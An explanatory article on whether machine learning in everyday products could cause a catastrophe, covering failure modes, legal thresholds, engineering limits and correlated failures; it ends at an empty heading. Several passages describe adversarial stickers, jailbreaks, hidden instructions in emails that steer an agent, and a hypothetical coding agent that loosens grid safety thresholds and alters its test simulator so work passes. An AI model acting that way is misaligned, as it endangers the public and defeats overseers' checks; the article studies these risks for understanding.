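# Could machine learning in everyday products cause a catastrophe, and what would rule it out?

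## What the question means

Machine learning (ML) is a way of making software in which a computer works out a program's behaviour from examples, instead of a programmer writing the rules. In ordinary products, ML orders the posts in a social media feed, moves junk mail out of an inbox, keeps cars in lane, buys and sells shares, and answers questions in a chatbot. More recently, it has begun to act for people online, sending their email or making purchases from their accounts. Everyday ML means machine learning inside products that the public or ordinary businesses use.

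When machine learning (ML) in an everyday product fails, the harm is usually small, such as a lost email or a wrong answer. People disagree about whether the harm could ever be very large, and whether anyone could show in advance that it won't be. According to the cannot-exclude argument, no evidence now available can show that an ML system is safe enough to exclude a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of a society. According to the bounded-failure view, everyday ML fails in ways that stay limited in size, place and duration. Much of the disagreement comes from how ML differs from other software, and some comes from people using "catastrophe" and "ruled out" in very different senses.

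### Learned numbers in place of written rules

A programmer who writes a spam filter by hand might include a rule that sends a message to the junk folder if the sender is unknown and the text mentions a lottery. Anyone who later wonders why a message went to junk can find that rule and read it.

To train a filter, engineers instead collect a large set of messages that people have already marked as spam or not spam. The filter begins as a mathematical formula containing a great many adjustable numbers, which engineers call parameters or weights, with more or less random starting values. The formula turns each message into a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the message is spam. A separate formula, the loss function, measures how far the scores lie from the marks that people gave. The training program then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would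 raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

The program repeats this many times over the whole set of messages, until the loss stops falling. The company then ships the formula with its final weights.

Modern models have millions or billions of weights. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by an expert committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, reports that training seldom brings the loss to zero. Even a model that makes no errors on its training examples may make errors on new ones. Mathematicians have proved limits on how large those errors can be, but the proofs rest on assumptions that the committee says do not hold in practice.

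Chatbots are trained the same way, but to predict the next word of a text. The training program hides that word, and the text supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label the examples by hand. Further training then adapts the model to particular tasks. The result is a general-purpose model, which can do many jobs without being built separately for each.

The trained filter's weights contain no line about lotteries. If the filter treats the word "lottery" as suspicious, that tendency is spread over thousands of numbers that also affect every other decision. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes a machine learning program's logic as lying in "inscrutable weights" where ordinary software has explicit instructions. Researchers are trying to extract explanations from the weights, but the National Academies committee judged in 2025 that nobody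 could yet inspect a large model's internals to find the gaps and errors in them.

Most products combine trained models with code written by people. In an email program, for example, people still write the code that fetches the mail and the line that moves a message once its score passes 0.9. Only the scoring comes from training, and engineers can check the rest in the usual way.

### Three ways a trained model goes wrong

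Distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers trained a model on and the data it processes in use. For example, the National Academies committee reports that models trained on images from one make of MRI scanner lose accuracy on images from another, and that models for diagnosing pneumonia do poorly on data from hospitals other than the one that supplied the training images. This can happen without any fault in the software, because the new images differ from the old ones in ways that affect the model's output. The same problem can arise when engineers train a model on simulations. It can also arise when a once-rare kind of case becomes common, because training tends to improve accuracy on common cases while reducing it on rare ones.

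An adversarial input is an input designed to make a model fail. In 2018 researchers put a few carefully designed stickers on stop signs, and an image-recognition model of the sort used in self-driving cars mistook the signs for speed limit signs. A human driver would still have recognized them as stop signs. Such attacks work because an image has so many pixels that a tiny change to each one adds up to a large change overall. An attacker can choose the changes so that together they push the image across the boundary the model has learned between one class and another. Researchers have used this method to make a well-known image classifier label a school bus as an ostrich, with changes the eye cannot detect. The equivalent for chatbots is a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around a model's safety training.

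A proxy objective is a measurable stand-in for what somebody actually wants. Suppose a company wants its feed to show people posts they will be glad to have read. It has no record of which posts those are, but it does record clicks, so its engineers train the ranking model to predict clicks and put the posts most likely to be clicked first. People click on a headline that promises a great deal even if the post delivers nothing, so the model puts that post at the top. More data will not fix this, because a model that predicts clicks better also finds misleading headlines more reliably.

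The three can lead to one another. Once publishers learn that the feed rewards clicks, some write headlines to exploit it. These headlines are a mild, commercial form of adversarial input, and they soon make the mix of headlines in the feed unlike the one the model was trained on.

### Why the usual checks do not carry over

Engineers who build software for aircraft or braking systems work down from hazards to requirements, to a design, and finally to code. Then they work back up, testing each piece against the requirement it was meant to meet. The process depends on being able to trace requirements to code and back. If the brakes are required to release pressure when a wheel locks, an assessor can find the lines of code that do it and the tests that exercise those lines. The assessor can also start from any line of code and find the requirement it serves.

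If a car must recognise pedestrians at night, no particular lines of code or identifiable group of weights carries out that requirement. As the National Academies committee puts it, the machine learning component has a set of training examples in place of a written specification. The set is always incomplete, because no one can collect every possible camera image in combination with every possible reading from the other sensors. Safety then depends on assuming smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples will get a response between the two correct answers. Some ML methods do not reliably behave this way.

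Mathematical proof has a similar problem. To prove that a program always detects cars, someone must first define in terms of pixels what it means for an image to contain a car, and nobody knows how to do that. Narrower properties can be proved, such as that no change to the input below a certain size will alter the model's answer, but the committee found that these methods do not scale to large networks.

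That leaves testing, but a test shows how a system will behave only if the test data resemble what the system will meet. The committee found that engineers cannot check this before release, particularly for components meant to recognise unfamiliar situations. Trained models are also harder to repair than hand-written rules, which a programmer can correct one at a time. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that short patches cannot rid a trained model of errors, and that its errors are hard to locate. Retraining to fix one case shifts weights that were handling other cases correctly.

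The committee is more cautious than some uses of its findings suggest. It says that tracing and code analysis "may not be sufficient" for ML components, and it points to other tools, such as monitors that watch a running system and models that report how uncertain they are. It also recommends dividing a system's working conditions into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing in rain, and requiring a set level of accuracy in each. But it found that current components fall short of the standards for safety-critical equipment, some of which call for failure rates below one in a billion, and it thought statistical learning alone could not close the gap. The study concerns machines that can injure people, and no comparable standard applies to a spam filter or a feed.

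### What the systems can do

A wrong output does harm only through whatever it changes, so it helps to sort everyday ML by what its outputs do.

| What the system does | Everyday examples | What an output changes directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks or classifies | Feeds, search results, spam filters, readers of medical scans | The order of a list, the folder a message lands in, a flag for a doctor |
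| Controls a machine | Lane keeping, self-driving cars, warehouse robots | Steering, braking, the movement of an arm |
| Trades | Automated buying and selling of shares | An order in a market, and so perhaps a price |
| Converses | Chatbots, customer service assistants | Words that a person reads and may act on |
| Acts as an agent | A general-purpose model with tools and permission to use them | Emails, purchases, files, other software |

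Errors can injure people most directly when a model controls a machine. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US crash investigators found that the car's vision system had alternately classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and the National Academies committee notes that this delayed the braking. A ranking error can hurt someone only by influencing what a person does. Agents are the hardest systems in the table to place, because the effect of an output depends on which tools the user has connected. The same general-purpose model may also serve as a chatbot in one product and an agent in another.

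The size of the risk depends on more than the type of product. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, list several other factors, including how serious the consequences of the system's actions are, how open its surroundings are and how many people it affects. A program that scores essays can do much more harm when it marks a national exam than when it comments on ungraded homework. A cleaning robot meets far more unexpected situations in a park than in a flat. They also say that a system affecting a community of 42 people probably has a lower maximum harm than one used worldwide. A consumer product can rank low on one factor and high on another. For example, each choice a large social media feed makes matters very little, but the feed makes such choices for a great many people at once.

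### How large is a catastrophe?

Legislators, companies and scholars use the word for harms that differ in size by a factor of millions.

The lowest figures are in law. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025; the archive of AI laws that publishes AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) carries the text. Under the act a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things:

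- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York has since adopted the same numbers. Its RAISE Act originally set the line at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but an amendment lowered it to more than 50, according to the law firm Cooley's commentary *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, according to the think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

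Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "catastrophic risk" to mean much larger harms. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the February version of its voluntary rules for managing risk, the term refers to the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company says that it uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with the thresholds in California's SB 53 in separate documents.

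Scholars of global risk set the bar about as high as Anthropic does, and sometimes attach a number. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order, as examples. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), a review that began with 3,437 documents, found that definitions vary. It reports that the common ones cover events that would kill a large share of humanity or badly lower well-being around the world, and reserve "existential risk" for extinction or something of similar magnitude, such as a permanent global collapse. Some studies have set the minimum death toll at a tenth of the world's population and others at a quarter. A tenth is now about 800 million people, 16 million times the number in SB 53.

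The answer depends on the definition of catastrophe. A crash that killed 60 people would exceed California's threshold but would be too small to count on any of the scholarly scales. Evidence that rules out a million deaths from a product may therefore not rule out 51.

A feed ranker could in principle contribute to any number of deaths without creating a "catastrophic risk" under California's SB 53, because the size of the harm is only part of the legal test. The act applies to frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A typical ranker only produces a score for each post, so it is not a foundation model, and no amount of computing power would make it a frontier model under the act. Even if a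 company built its ranker on a frontier model, ordering posts would not fall under the act's categories of weapons assistance, unsupervised crime or escape from control. And if the damage came from years of small effects on a great many people, it would be hard to describe as the single incident the act requires.

The statute's reach doesn't show whether feeds are safe or dangerous. The legislature knew it was limiting the statute's scope. It stated in its findings that foundation models from smaller companies, or ones behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation.

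### What it takes to rule one out

No engineer can show that a machine will never do harm. The National Academies committee calls it a common misconception that a system is either safe or unsafe. In safety engineering, risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, and a system counts as safe when its risk is below the level society decides to tolerate.

To rule out a catastrophe, someone must specify a severity S, a probability p and a confidence C, then show with confidence C that the chance of the system causing harm of severity S or worse is below p. For example, the claim could be "We are 95 percent confident that the chance of this product killing more than a thousand people in any one year is below one in a million."

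Statements of this kind are possible in commercial aviation. The committee cites a fatality risk for jet airliners of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. That is about one in nine million, so a person who took a flight every day would fly for some 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. The severity here is a fatal accident, the probability is the cited rate, and confidence in that rate comes from the very large number of flights.

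Confidence in an estimate is different from the probability estimated, but people tend to forget it because the two seem alike. Suppose two engineers each estimate that their product will fail once in a million uses, one from decades of service records and the other from an afternoon's trial. Although their estimates are the same, only the engineer with the records can rule much out.

The probability also needs a unit. If the risk is one in a million per device per year, a company with a million devices in use should expect about one such event a year. For a catastrophe, the relevant unit is usually all copies of the product together, because the public bears the risk from all of them.

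Current rules mostly leave open what would count as ruling out a catastrophe. The definition in California's SB 53 gives severity in numbers, but it uses the phrase "foreseeable and material" instead of a probability and includes no level of confidence. Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their systems will not lead to the harms it lists, but concedes that actors may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. As of November 2026, California had no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

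"We cannot rule it out" is a statement about evidence. People can say it of a very unlikely event if nobody can show how unlikely it is. They may be able to rule out a catastrophe at one in a hundred, by showing that its probability is lower than that, but not at one in a billion.

### The premises of each position

The cannot-exclude argument runs as follows.

1. To rule out a catastrophe from a system, somebody needs evidence that its probability is below a stated level.
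2. Nobody can get this evidence by reading the model, because its behaviour lies in numbers that nobody can translate into rules.
3. Nobody can get it from tests alone, because tests cover a sample of inputs, and nobody can check before release that the sample resembles what the system will meet.
4. Everyday ML works in open settings, among people and other software, where new inputs and new combinations keep turning up.
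5. Nobody has listed every route from such a system's errors to very large harm and shown that each is closed.
6. So nobody can now rule out a catastrophe from a current ML system.

The bounded-failure view starts from the product's surroundings.

1. An ML system can do harm only through the things that its outputs change.
2. In everyday products each output changes something small, such as one message, one car's course or one order for shares.
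3. Errors in different places seldom coincide, and people notice and correct them before they add up.
4. Limits outside the model, such as emergency brakes, spending caps and human approval, hold however the model behaves, and engineers can check them by ordinary methods.
5. A catastrophe would therefore need a great many errors and failed limits at the same time, or an ability that the product does not have.
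6. So the failures of everyday ML stay limited in size, place and duration, and the probability of a catastrophe is low enough to rule one out.

The two lists conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The bounded-failure view does not depend on interpreting a model's weights or testing it on every input, so someone can hold that view and still accept that nobody can do either. The lists do conflict over whether errors stay separate when millions of products run the same model, and whether anyone can list the routes to very large harm completely enough to know that the limits cover them.

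## What keeps most failures small

The view that failures stay bounded is easiest to defend as a claim about products rather than models. Its defenders care about how much damage a mistake does before something outside the model stops it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue this way at length in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They would rather stop AI systems from getting dangerous amounts of power than rely on the systems to use it well.

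The size of a single failure is roughly three numbers multiplied together, the loss product:

loss = loss per action × actions before someone stops it × copies failing together

An action is one output that takes effect, such as moving a message to junk or sending a payment. A copy is the system as it runs for one customer. A small factor can offset a large one. For example, a spam filter can misplace thousands of newsletters without leaving anyone much worse off.

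### Six limits

Engineers can restrict the range of outputs. In *Planning for Mistakes* (2025), Kaestner and Vasilescu of Carnegie Mellon University show a short program that uses a language model to judge the mood of customers' emails. The model may generate any text, but the surrounding code accepts only 1, 0 or −1 and replaces everything else with 0. If an email contains hidden instructions for the model, the worst result is one wrong score in a report. The same approach works for quantities. The smart toaster in their example has a maximum toasting time and an extra heat sensor, so a bad prediction burns the toast but doesn't set fire to the kitchen.

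A narrow output can still do great harm if it opens a floodgate, so the second limit is on authority. Security engineers follow the rule of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access its task requires. An aircraft's entertainment system, for example, should have no connection to its flight controls. Car makers have broken this rule. Kaestner and Vasilescu describe cars whose main components share one communication line with no access control, so a malicious music file could reach the brakes and the engine. They also compare their mood-scoring program with an agent that can fetch and send email. The agent's code carries out whichever of the two actions the model picks, so a hidden instruction could make it send mail to a stranger.

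Most products also keep their users separate. When a strange message causes an error in the filter on one person's inbox, other inboxes are unaffected as long as the accounts share nothing that the error can damage. The warship USS Yorktown had no such separation in 1997. Someone entered invalid data in a database, the software tried to divide by zero, and the whole network crashed, leaving the ship unable to move for three hours. Separation does not stop copies that share a flaw from failing at the same time.

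A person or a machine may be able to step in when a model makes a mistake. In a self-driving car, a complex model can steer while a much simpler program checks for lane departure and overrides the model with a safe command. People are less dependable in this role because they tire of notifications and grow complacent. Narayanan and Kapoor think requiring human approval for every action usually fails, because either the person starts approving everything without checking or a less safe competitor that skips the approvals wins the business. They prefer monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, and circuit breakers that halt the system once it crosses a set threshold.

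Some effects are reversible. A user can override a thermostat, return a mistaken purchase or appeal against a ban for spamming. If somebody notices the error in time, the loss from each action is limited to the time and money it takes to notice and undo it. This doesn't help with actions that can't be undone, such as sending a resignation letter that the boss has already read.

The last limit is the operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. For an automated car, it might be dry motorways in daylight at up to 100 kilometres an hour. The idea comes from automated driving, and Khlaaf (2023) extended it to AI in general in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. Once the conditions are written down, assessors know where to look for hazards. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich,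 2025) lists defining the domain as the first step of traditional safety engineering, before the scenarios and the hazard analysis.

A written domain limits risk only if the product stays within it. A car whose domain excludes fog has to detect fog and then slow or stop. A domain can also omit people its designers never considered. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, who uses a wheelchair, reported that a food delivery robot had trapped her on Forbes Avenue in Pittsburgh. A robot two feet tall can do little damage by force, but it can block someone who needs to leave the road. General-purpose models have no domain until someone builds a product around them. Khlaaf therefore judged their risks intractable to evaluate, because nobody could work through all the possible uses. A spam filter built on such a model does have a domain, which is the mail arriving at one service.

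### One model in three jobs

Suppose a company uses the same language model in three email features, each with a million customers (all figures here are invented). An unusual style of invoice confuses the model, and 100 customers of each feature start receiving such invoices in the same week.

In the spam filter, the model sends genuine invoices to junk. It misfiles 30 before the customer checks the folder, and each costs the customer an average of $1 in wasted time and late fees. In the reply drafter, the model writes replies that agree to charges the customer doesn't owe. The customer reads every draft and deletes most of the bad ones, but misses two, which cost $20 each. In the agent, the model pays the false charges itself, making 25 payments of $200 each before the customer sees a bank statement.

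| Job | Loss per action | Actions before someone stops it | Copies failing together | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | $1 | 30 | 100 | $3,000 |
| Reply drafter | $20 | 2 | 100 | $4,000 |
| Payment agent | $200 | 25 | 100 | $500,000 |
| Payment agent with two limits | $50 | 3 | 100 | $15,000 |

In the last row, the company caps each payment at $50 and makes the agent stop after three payments to a new payee until the customer confirms. The model is no more accurate than before, but the loss falls by 97 percent. This example shows the bounded-failure view at its best, because the company achieved that reduction without interpreting any of the model's weights.

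The table gives typical values, but ruling out a catastrophe requires upper bounds. The $50 cap is an upper bound if the code that enforces it works. The figure of 25 payments isn't, because another customer might be on holiday for a month. Nothing in the design limits the number of copies to 100 either. If the fault reached all one million accounts, even the agent with both limits would cost its customers $150 million. The multiplication also assumes that losses simply add up, which would be wrong if the missing payments bankrupted a supplier that other firms relied on.

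### Will companies keep the limits in place?

Engineers know how to build all six limits, but companies still have to choose to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that most will, because organisations hand over authority to AI in stages. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run something important. They also expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to make business sense.

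Narayanan and Kapoor's main commercial evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and has the best safety outcomes of the four companies they compare. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, which helped put it behind Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe poor safety records helped cause these failures. Four companies is a small sample, and the essay also includes a counterexample. Social media companies arguably neglected the safety of their recommendation algorithms, and market pressure did not correct them. Harm from a feed is much harder to trace to a product than harm from a car crash, and the research on it remains contested. The market argument therefore holds for products whose failures customers can see and blame on the maker.

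Narayanan and Kapoor also concede an exception. An agent that controlled almost every consumer device might misbehave and cause "catastrophically widespread data loss". Nearly all the devices in use would then fail together. They answer that such a concentration of power would be a bigger problem than the accident, and that policy should prevent it by favouring decentralisation. This is a reason to avoid the situation, but it leaves open whether the situation will arise.

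"AI as Normal Technology" describes catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. In catastrophic misalignment, an advanced system acts against its developer's or user's intentions with disastrous results. The paper compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the question.

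Their later writing places the limits where they did before, but asks more of governments. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In 2026 they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They accepted that although organisations adopt new technology slowly, which delays its effects on jobs, attackers don't have to wait for them. Safety from misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. They did not expect a smooth transition by default, and named schools, hospitals and power grids among the poorly defended systems at real risk.

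By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, is the most neglected defence and must become central. Much of the protection they have in mind therefore does not exist yet.

The 2025 slides for *Machine Learning in Production*, a Carnegie Mellon University course taught by Kaestner and Vasilescu, also dismissed existential risk as "not a real concern for the kind of ML-enabled products we consider here". The spring 2024 slides had said the same of all AI alignment. The narrower 2025 wording fits the rest of the lecture better, since the lecture treats a feed that optimises for clicks and harms teenagers' mental health as a practical alignment problem. The claim rests on a principle taught in the same lecture, not on a calculation. The principle is that safety belongs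 to whole systems, so engineers can build a safe system from unreliable parts by adding safeguards and redundancy. Reliable parts can still make an unsafe system. For example, a stronger gas tank fails less often but does more damage when it does fail.

An earlier version of the view relied on specialisation. *Why I'm Optimistic About Near-Term AI Risk*, a forum post from May 2022, predicted that companies would distil general models into smaller ones for particular tasks, and that these smaller models would pose little existential risk for about a decade. Commenters objected that several specialised systems could interact to cause great harm, and that laboratories would pursue general AI anyway. Companies do build small models for single tasks, but they have also put general-purpose models with access to tools into consumer products.

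### Systems that imitate people

How engineers train a system may also limit what it will attempt. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, consider very advanced systems that learn to imitate human behaviour from examples. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would then accept human extinction. An advanced imitator should imitate well, so it would very likely not seize control and let humanity die out, because that would be an extremely poor imitation of a person. They also rebut six counterarguments, most of which involve a subroutine hijacking the imitator's behaviour for its own ends.

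Cohen and Hutter do not extend this reassurance to reinforcement learning agents that plan over long periods. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for results, which pushes it to be as competent as possible, whether or not a human would act that way. Cohen and Hutter think a sufficiently competent agent of this kind could make extinction likely under plausible conditions, and they want regulators to treat the two technologies differently.

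A reader of the paper's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted the conclusion but not the reasoning. This reader argued that no human has ever been able to take control of everybody, so nobody knows what people would do with that ability. Another reader answered that most people have little appetite for unlimited power and acquire power gradually, and that a good imitator would share these habits. The first reader replied that people gain power slowly because they can't gain it faster. The objection is sound, and it moves the case for safety from human motives to limited power. The first reader expected imitators to be safe because they would not be very powerful, which is the bounded-failure view again.

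The argument has two further gaps when applied to everyday ML. First, Cohen and Hutter's reasoning fits a chatbot's initial training, when it learns to imitate human text, better than the finished product, which companies have trained further, often with rewards. Second, the reasoning covers only extinction. People have committed fraud, sabotage and mass murder, so a faithful imitation of a person could do the same, and the argument cannot rule out harm on the scale of the 50-death threshold in California's SB 53.

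### A theorem about limited ability

There is some mathematical support for the idea that weak systems are safer. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents with consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. The designer's true preferences give every outcome a value between −1 and 1, but they are too complicated to write down, so the agent maximises a proxy for them.

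Their definition of catastrophe counts no deaths. It compares the agent's average result, as the designer would value it, with two baselines:

- The contemporary value, V₀, is the best average result of any policy chosen without knowledge of the world or of the designer's preferences. Such a policy is useless and mostly harmless. A humanoid robot with random settings falls over and lies there.
- The primordial value is the average result when a supremely capable agent pursues the best objective that anyone could choose without that knowledge. In the cases the paper has in mind this is close to zero, because the agent rearranges the world to suit an essentially arbitrary goal.

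Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between these two levels.

Under the paper's opening theorem, a proxy must carry at least D/p bits of information about the true preferences to keep a fully capable agent above the threshold. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the highest of these chances. D measures the gap between the threshold and the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. With invented values of 0.5 for the threshold, 0.01 for the arbitrary goal and one in a billion for p, D is about 2.3 bits and the proxy needs 2.3 billion bits. That is about 290 megabytes, which a company could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is prohibitive. For a coding agent, they suggest terabytes to specify one outcome, multiplied by the millions or billions of outcomes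 in a contingency plan. The danger to a capable agent's designer therefore depends heavily on estimates that the proof does not provide. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, although a second version relaxes this for groups of similar outcomes.

The result that matters most for everyday ML is the one they call Goldilocks' Law. It restrains the agent by making it choose a mixture of policies that maximises

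λ × (average proxy reward) − (distance from the harmless baseline)

The baseline is an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, those that achieve V₀. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The optimisation pressure is λ, and when it is small, the agent stays close to the baseline.

The theorem assumes that the number of policies and outcomes is finite, and that there is some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in how well they serve the designer in the actual world. Then, however few bits the designer can communicate, some proxy that fits in those bits and some λ above zero give an average result better than V₀, so the agent does some good and avoids catastrophe as the paper defines it. This works because the agent only has to shift a little weight towards the better policies in a set that was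 already harmless.

This supports the claim that limited ability protects, and that making a system more capable without fixing its imperfect objective can make a useful product dangerous. It is weak evidence about any particular product, because the theorem shows that a suitable λ and proxy exist but gives no way to find them or to tell whether a company has done so. The theorem also concerns averages. If V₀ is 0.5, a policy that gives 0.6 almost always and −1, the worst possible value, once in a million uses still averages about 0.6 and passes, but someone trying to rule out a catastrophe needs to know about the one-in-a-million case. Finally, developers often stop training early and release a model with fixed weights. Marklund and colleagues say that such a model does not explicitly optimise an objective in use, and they leave the question of when it is safe to future work.

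In their main example, which is also relevant to the six limits, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. An agent that acted at random would do little damage, because it would struggle to get even one change accepted. A very capable agent could discover that most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. It could then loosen the thresholds and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass, creating a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The thresholds and the simulator are limits outside the model only while the agent has no permission to edit them.

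### Smaller failures, or only rarer ones

A $50 cap on each payment keeps every mistaken payment small. If the customer instead has to approve each payment and catches 99 of every 100 mistakes, mistaken payments become rarer, but one that gets through can still empty the account. Both measures reduce the average loss, but only the cap reduces the largest possible loss.

Of the six limits, narrow outputs and withheld permissions reduce the size of the worst failure, as long as the code that enforces them works. Human attention, most monitoring, and training a model to behave well instead reduce how often a bad action gets through. Critics of the bounded-failure view focus on this second group. They argue that current safety methods for advanced AI make failures less frequent but don't eliminate very large ones. If so, a long record of recovering from small failures would be poor evidence about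 large ones, unless the worst possible failure shrank at least as fast as the systems grew more capable.

Defenders answer that harm would grow in stages, roughly as AI's abilities have. Before a disaster on the scale of extinction, they would expect many smaller bad outcomes, each larger than the last, which would warn people and give them a chance to respond. They admit that people might see the warnings and fail to act.

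Whether small failures come before large ones depends partly on decisions that have nothing to do with a model's ability. In the invented example, the loss rose from $4,000 to $500,000 when the company let the same model pay invoices instead of drafting replies. A company could make that change in one software update, with no failures of intermediate size to warn it. Narayanan and Kapoor's practice of granting authority in stages would restore those warnings wherever companies follow it.

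The critics' objection is weak when applied to a spam filter that can only move messages between folders, because a single copy can't cause a rare, enormous failure. It is much stronger for an agent with wide permissions, where the claim that failures stay small depends on how good the evidence is that each cap will hold.

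## When many copies fail at once

In the bounded-failure view, the number of copies failing together, one factor in the loss product, is small because errors in different places seldom coincide. The exception is what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which many units fail at the same time because they share something, such as a model, an update or a supplier.

### How a small correlation changes the numbers

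Suppose people use a product n times in a day, and each use has the same chance p of failing. On average np uses fail, whether or not the failures have anything to do with one another. The spread around that average is another matter. Let r be the correlation between the failures of any two uses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail or succeed together. The variance of the number of failures, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

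variance = np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The first part, np(1 − p), is the variance for independent uses. The second part comes from pairs: each use can be paired with n − 1 others, and each pairing adds r times the variance of a single use. A small r hardly matters with ten uses, but with a billion uses it is multiplied by almost a billion.

With a billion uses a day and a p of one in a million, the average is 1,000 failures a day. If the uses are independent, the standard deviation is about 32, and a day with 1,200 failures would be extremely unlikely. If r is 0.001, the standard deviation is about 32,000. Since there can't be fewer than zero failures, nearly all of that spread must come from rare days with far more than 1,000 failures.

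The formula gives no limit on how bad those days are. Two invented products show why:

- Product A has no failures on 999 days out of 1,000. On the remaining day, a shared fault makes a million uses fail.
- Product B has about 999 unrelated failures every day. Once in a billion days, all billion uses fail.

Both products average 1,000 failures a day, with an r of about 0.001 and a standard deviation of about 32,000, but product B's worst day is a thousand times worse than product A's. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves a related result, that two groups of three or more AI models can have the same error rates and pairwise correlations but differ in how often all their members fail together. Knowing r is therefore not enough to rule out a catastrophe.

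The value of r depends on the copies' inputs as well as on the model. Copies usually make the same mistake when they get the same input, so r stays low largely because they get different inputs. A shared flaw causes a mass failure when something triggers it in many copies at once. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). All those cars shared the fault, but they came to closed ramps one at a time, so the failures were scattered.

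### One algorithm for every employer

Firms that use the same model share its errors. Computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, and have studied it mostly in hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that it can do harm even without a sudden failure. In the paper's example, two firms hire in turn from the same applicants. If they share a ranking, the second firm hires the next applicant on a list with the same mistakes, whereas a ranking of its own would add new information. A shared ranking can therefore lead to worse hiring overall even when it is more accurate than either firm's own, and even though each firm does best for itself by adopting it.

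In 2022 Bommasani and colleagues raised a different worry, systemic exclusion. If one employer's algorithm wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant can try another employer. But if all employers use the same algorithm, or algorithms built from the same components, they may all reject that person. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with real CVs and simulated firms. Each of 20 firms picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of the model's ranking. About a fifth of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' choices had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3 percent. Part of the gap is harmless, since competent firms ought to agree that some applicants don't suit the job.

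Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that an algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without under any system, and a shared algorithm only affects which ten. They take the loss of information more seriously, but point out that one algorithm could in principle pool all the information that many separate ones use. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the welfare lost in one kind of hiring market and finds no grave risk there.

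The hiring example is reassuring because the number of jobs is fixed. When a shared ranking wrongly rejects one applicant, another gets the post, which offsets some of the loss. There is no such offset when a shared fault stops a hundred cars in traffic.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

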